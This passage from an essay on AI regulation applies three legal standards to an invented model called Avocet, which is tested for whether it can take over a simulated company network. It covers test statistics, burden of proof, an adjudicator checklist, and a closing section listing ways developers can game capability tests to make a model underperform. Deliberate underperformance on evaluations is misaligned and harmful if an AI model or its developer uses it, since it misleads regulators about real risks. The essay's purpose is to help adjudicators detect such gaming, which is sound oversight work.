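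If the clause doesn't specify who tests, the developer will choose the testers and decide when they stop. The packaging rules limit any one tester's influence by letting nobody test more than 30% of the children in a group. For AI models, Zhang recommends recording in advance how the elicitation effort matches the assumed attacker, and giving participants enough time to become proficient. If a team spends the first month of a three-month test learning the tools, it has only two months to attack.

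The burden of proof decides close cases, and if the clause doesn't assign it, the court will apply its usual rule. Under the 1987 missile treaty, a canister of the type used to launch a banned missile counted as a missile unless its owner proved to the other side's satisfaction that it was empty. Developers will object that they can't know what every stranger can do. Companies sharing anonymised data made a similar objection at an EDPB event, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. The objection is weaker here because the developer has to consider only one hypothetical team with a known budget.

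If a clause doesn't address later findings, the parties may dispute when the breach began and which copies it covers. Under the missile treaty, if one missile was in the banned range, all missiles of its type counted as being in that range. A similar rule for AI models would stop a developer from arguing that a laboratory tested somebody else's copy.

### The dispute over Avocet

Avocet's developer hosts the model and lets customers fine-tune it. The only task in Schedule 1 is to take control of a simulated company network, which the regulator keeps in an archive.

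**January.** The developer's five specialists spend three months and the full $100,000. Avocet fails in all 200 attempts. Nobody has demonstrated the capability, so Avocet is legal under the demonstrated clause. It is illegal under the merely possible clause, because someone could retrain a model of its size to do the task.

The reasonably elicitable clause is harder to apply. The 200 failures put the success rate below about 1.5% for the methods this team used, but they come from only one project. Even if half of all matching teams would succeed, a single team would fail half the time. Five independent teams would all have to fail to make it unlikely that half of matching teams would succeed (0.5⁵, or about 3%), and five teams would cost $500,000.

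It would be unreasonable to require that before every release, so the court should also look at why Avocet failed. Guidance from METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix, from real limits on what a model can do. The logs show that Avocet lost track of its plan in every run and that the team tried every known remedy. The developer has shown that the reference actor would probably fail, so Avocet is legal for now.

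In June, an outside laboratory spends $40,000 and gets Avocet to succeed in 70 of 200 attempts, or 35%. The demonstrated-capability clause still doesn't apply, because the threshold is 50%.

The 35% success rate greatly understates how damaging the result is under the reasonably elicitable clause. In 45 of the failed runs, the laboratory's own login tool crashed. Without those runs, Avocet succeeded in 70 of 155 attempts, or 45%. The reference actor would still have $60,000 to fix the tool and improve the method. The developer's only evidence is its January test, which didn't use this method. The developer therefore can't show that the actor would probably fail, so Avocet is over the threshold. If the regulator had the burden of proof, the developer could easily win.

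The laboratory's method relied on a coding assistant that went on sale in April, so the finding can't be backdated to January. The developer has seven days from notice to restrict the model. If it thinks the result is wrong, it can pay another team to continue from where the laboratory stopped.

In December, a researcher publishes a new method that, for $3,000, gets Avocet to succeed in 120 of 200 attempts, or 60%. Avocet is now illegal under all three clauses. With 200 attempts, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is above about 54%. Twelve successes in 20 attempts would also be 60%, but the true rate could then be as low as 39%, which is why the demonstrated clause requires at least 100 attempts.

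### Changing one fact at a time

The answers in the table show whether Avocet has the prohibited capability in January, June and December, in that order. All the facts are invented.

| Facts | Demonstrated | Reasonably elicitable | Merely possible | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | No, no, yes | No, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes | – |
| December method public before January | No, no, yes | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes | The reference actor already had the method |
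| Weights released in January | No, no, yes | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes | The developer must rule out a much stronger actor |
| Developer declined an outside test in January | No, no, yes | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes | The developer can't rely on its own test |

**The method was already public.** Suppose the December method had appeared in a paper the previous November. Using it in January would have cost only $12,000, even at four times the December price. The regulator should confirm this by rerunning the method with the tools available in January. The clause gives the reference actor every public method, so it would not help the developer to show that its own specialists matched that actor and missed the paper. Without this rule, a developer could benefit from hiring people who don't keep up with research.

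The answers under the demonstrated clause are the same as before because nobody tried the method on Avocet until December. The developer would probably also have to pay a fine under the reasonably elicitable clause, since a careful team should have found the paper.

**The developer released the weights.** Suppose Schedule 2 gives the reference actor $1 million and a year, and includes methods likely to appear in the next two years. If costs halve every six months, $1 million in two years will buy work that costs $16 million in January. The developer's $100,000 test can't show that such an actor would probably fail, so the developer could host Avocet in January but not publish the weights.

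That rule is demanding and would block some models that turn out to be harmless. But as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out, a developer probably can't find a test team that represents the whole machine-learning research community. The paper suggests forecasting improvements and rerunning tests as methods advance. Rerunning tests is less useful once the weights are public. Without Schedule 2, the answers would be the same as in the original case, and the June finding would come five months too late to stop the release.

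In January a qualified laboratory offers to test Avocet for free, and the developer refuses without giving a reason. The refusal has no consequences for the developer under the demonstrated clause. Under the reasonably elicitable clause, the developer can no longer rely on its own 200 failures, so it can't meet its burden.

This answer rests on missing evidence about Avocet, not proof that the model is dangerous. The restriction should therefore end if the developer accepts a test and the laboratory also fails to elicit the capability. A developer can have good reasons to refuse a laboratory, for example if it has poor security or works for a competitor, but should then propose another tester. The European Commission's Code of Practice is more lenient toward a provider that searches for outside evaluators and can't find any, which is fair because that provider hasn't refused anyone.

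### A checklist for the adjudicator

1. **Identify the model.** Establish which weights the testers used, and whether the safeguards were on.
2. **Check the task and the count.** Make sure that the test matches the task in the law. Find out what counted as an attempt and what happened to runs that crashed or never finished.
3. **Work out what the failures rule out.** Use the upper-bound calculation for failed trials, and remember that it covers only the methods and budgets the testers tried.
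4. **Compare the testers with the reference actor.** Look at their skill, money, time and access. A test by a stronger team is good evidence if it fails, but weaker evidence if it succeeds.
5. **Read the logs of failed runs.** Ask whether each common failure had an obvious fix and whether the actor could have afforded it.
6. **Date every method.** If a success came later, have somebody repeat it using only what was available on the assessment date.
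7. **Run the control.** Give the same tools to a harmless model of similar size, to check that the ability came from the disputed one.
8. **Weigh what remains uncertain.** The *Wands* factors from patent law help with long projects, and the "readily" factors from firearms law help with quick conversions.
9. **Apply the burden of proof.** Do this only after the other evidence is in, and state whether it decided the case.
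10. **Consider fault separately.** Ask whether the decisive method was published, secret or not yet invented at the time of release, and choose the penalty accordingly.

### Signs that someone is gaming the standard

A developer can follow every written rule and still try to fail its own tests. An adjudicator should be suspicious when:

- testers stopped while the success rate was still rising, although they had money left
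- the token budget was lower than the one the developer offers its customers
- the test plan changed after the first results came in
- the developer refuses outside testers for security reasons but gives customers the same access
- a partner company sells the scaffold or fine-tuning data that the model needs to cross the threshold
- the release comes just before a scheduled update to the official test.

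None of these proves bad faith. A team might stop early because its staff were needed elsewhere. But the developer should have to explain each one, and the logs should support its explanation.

Regulators and rival governments can also game the standard, either by giving testers secret data that the reference actor wouldn't have or by trying many scaffolds and reporting only the best score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40% with each of 20 scaffolds, and testers make 20 attempts with each. The chance that at least one scaffold will score 60% or more by luck is about 69%. The adjudicator should ask how many scaffolds the testers tried, and have them repeat the test with the top-scoring one.
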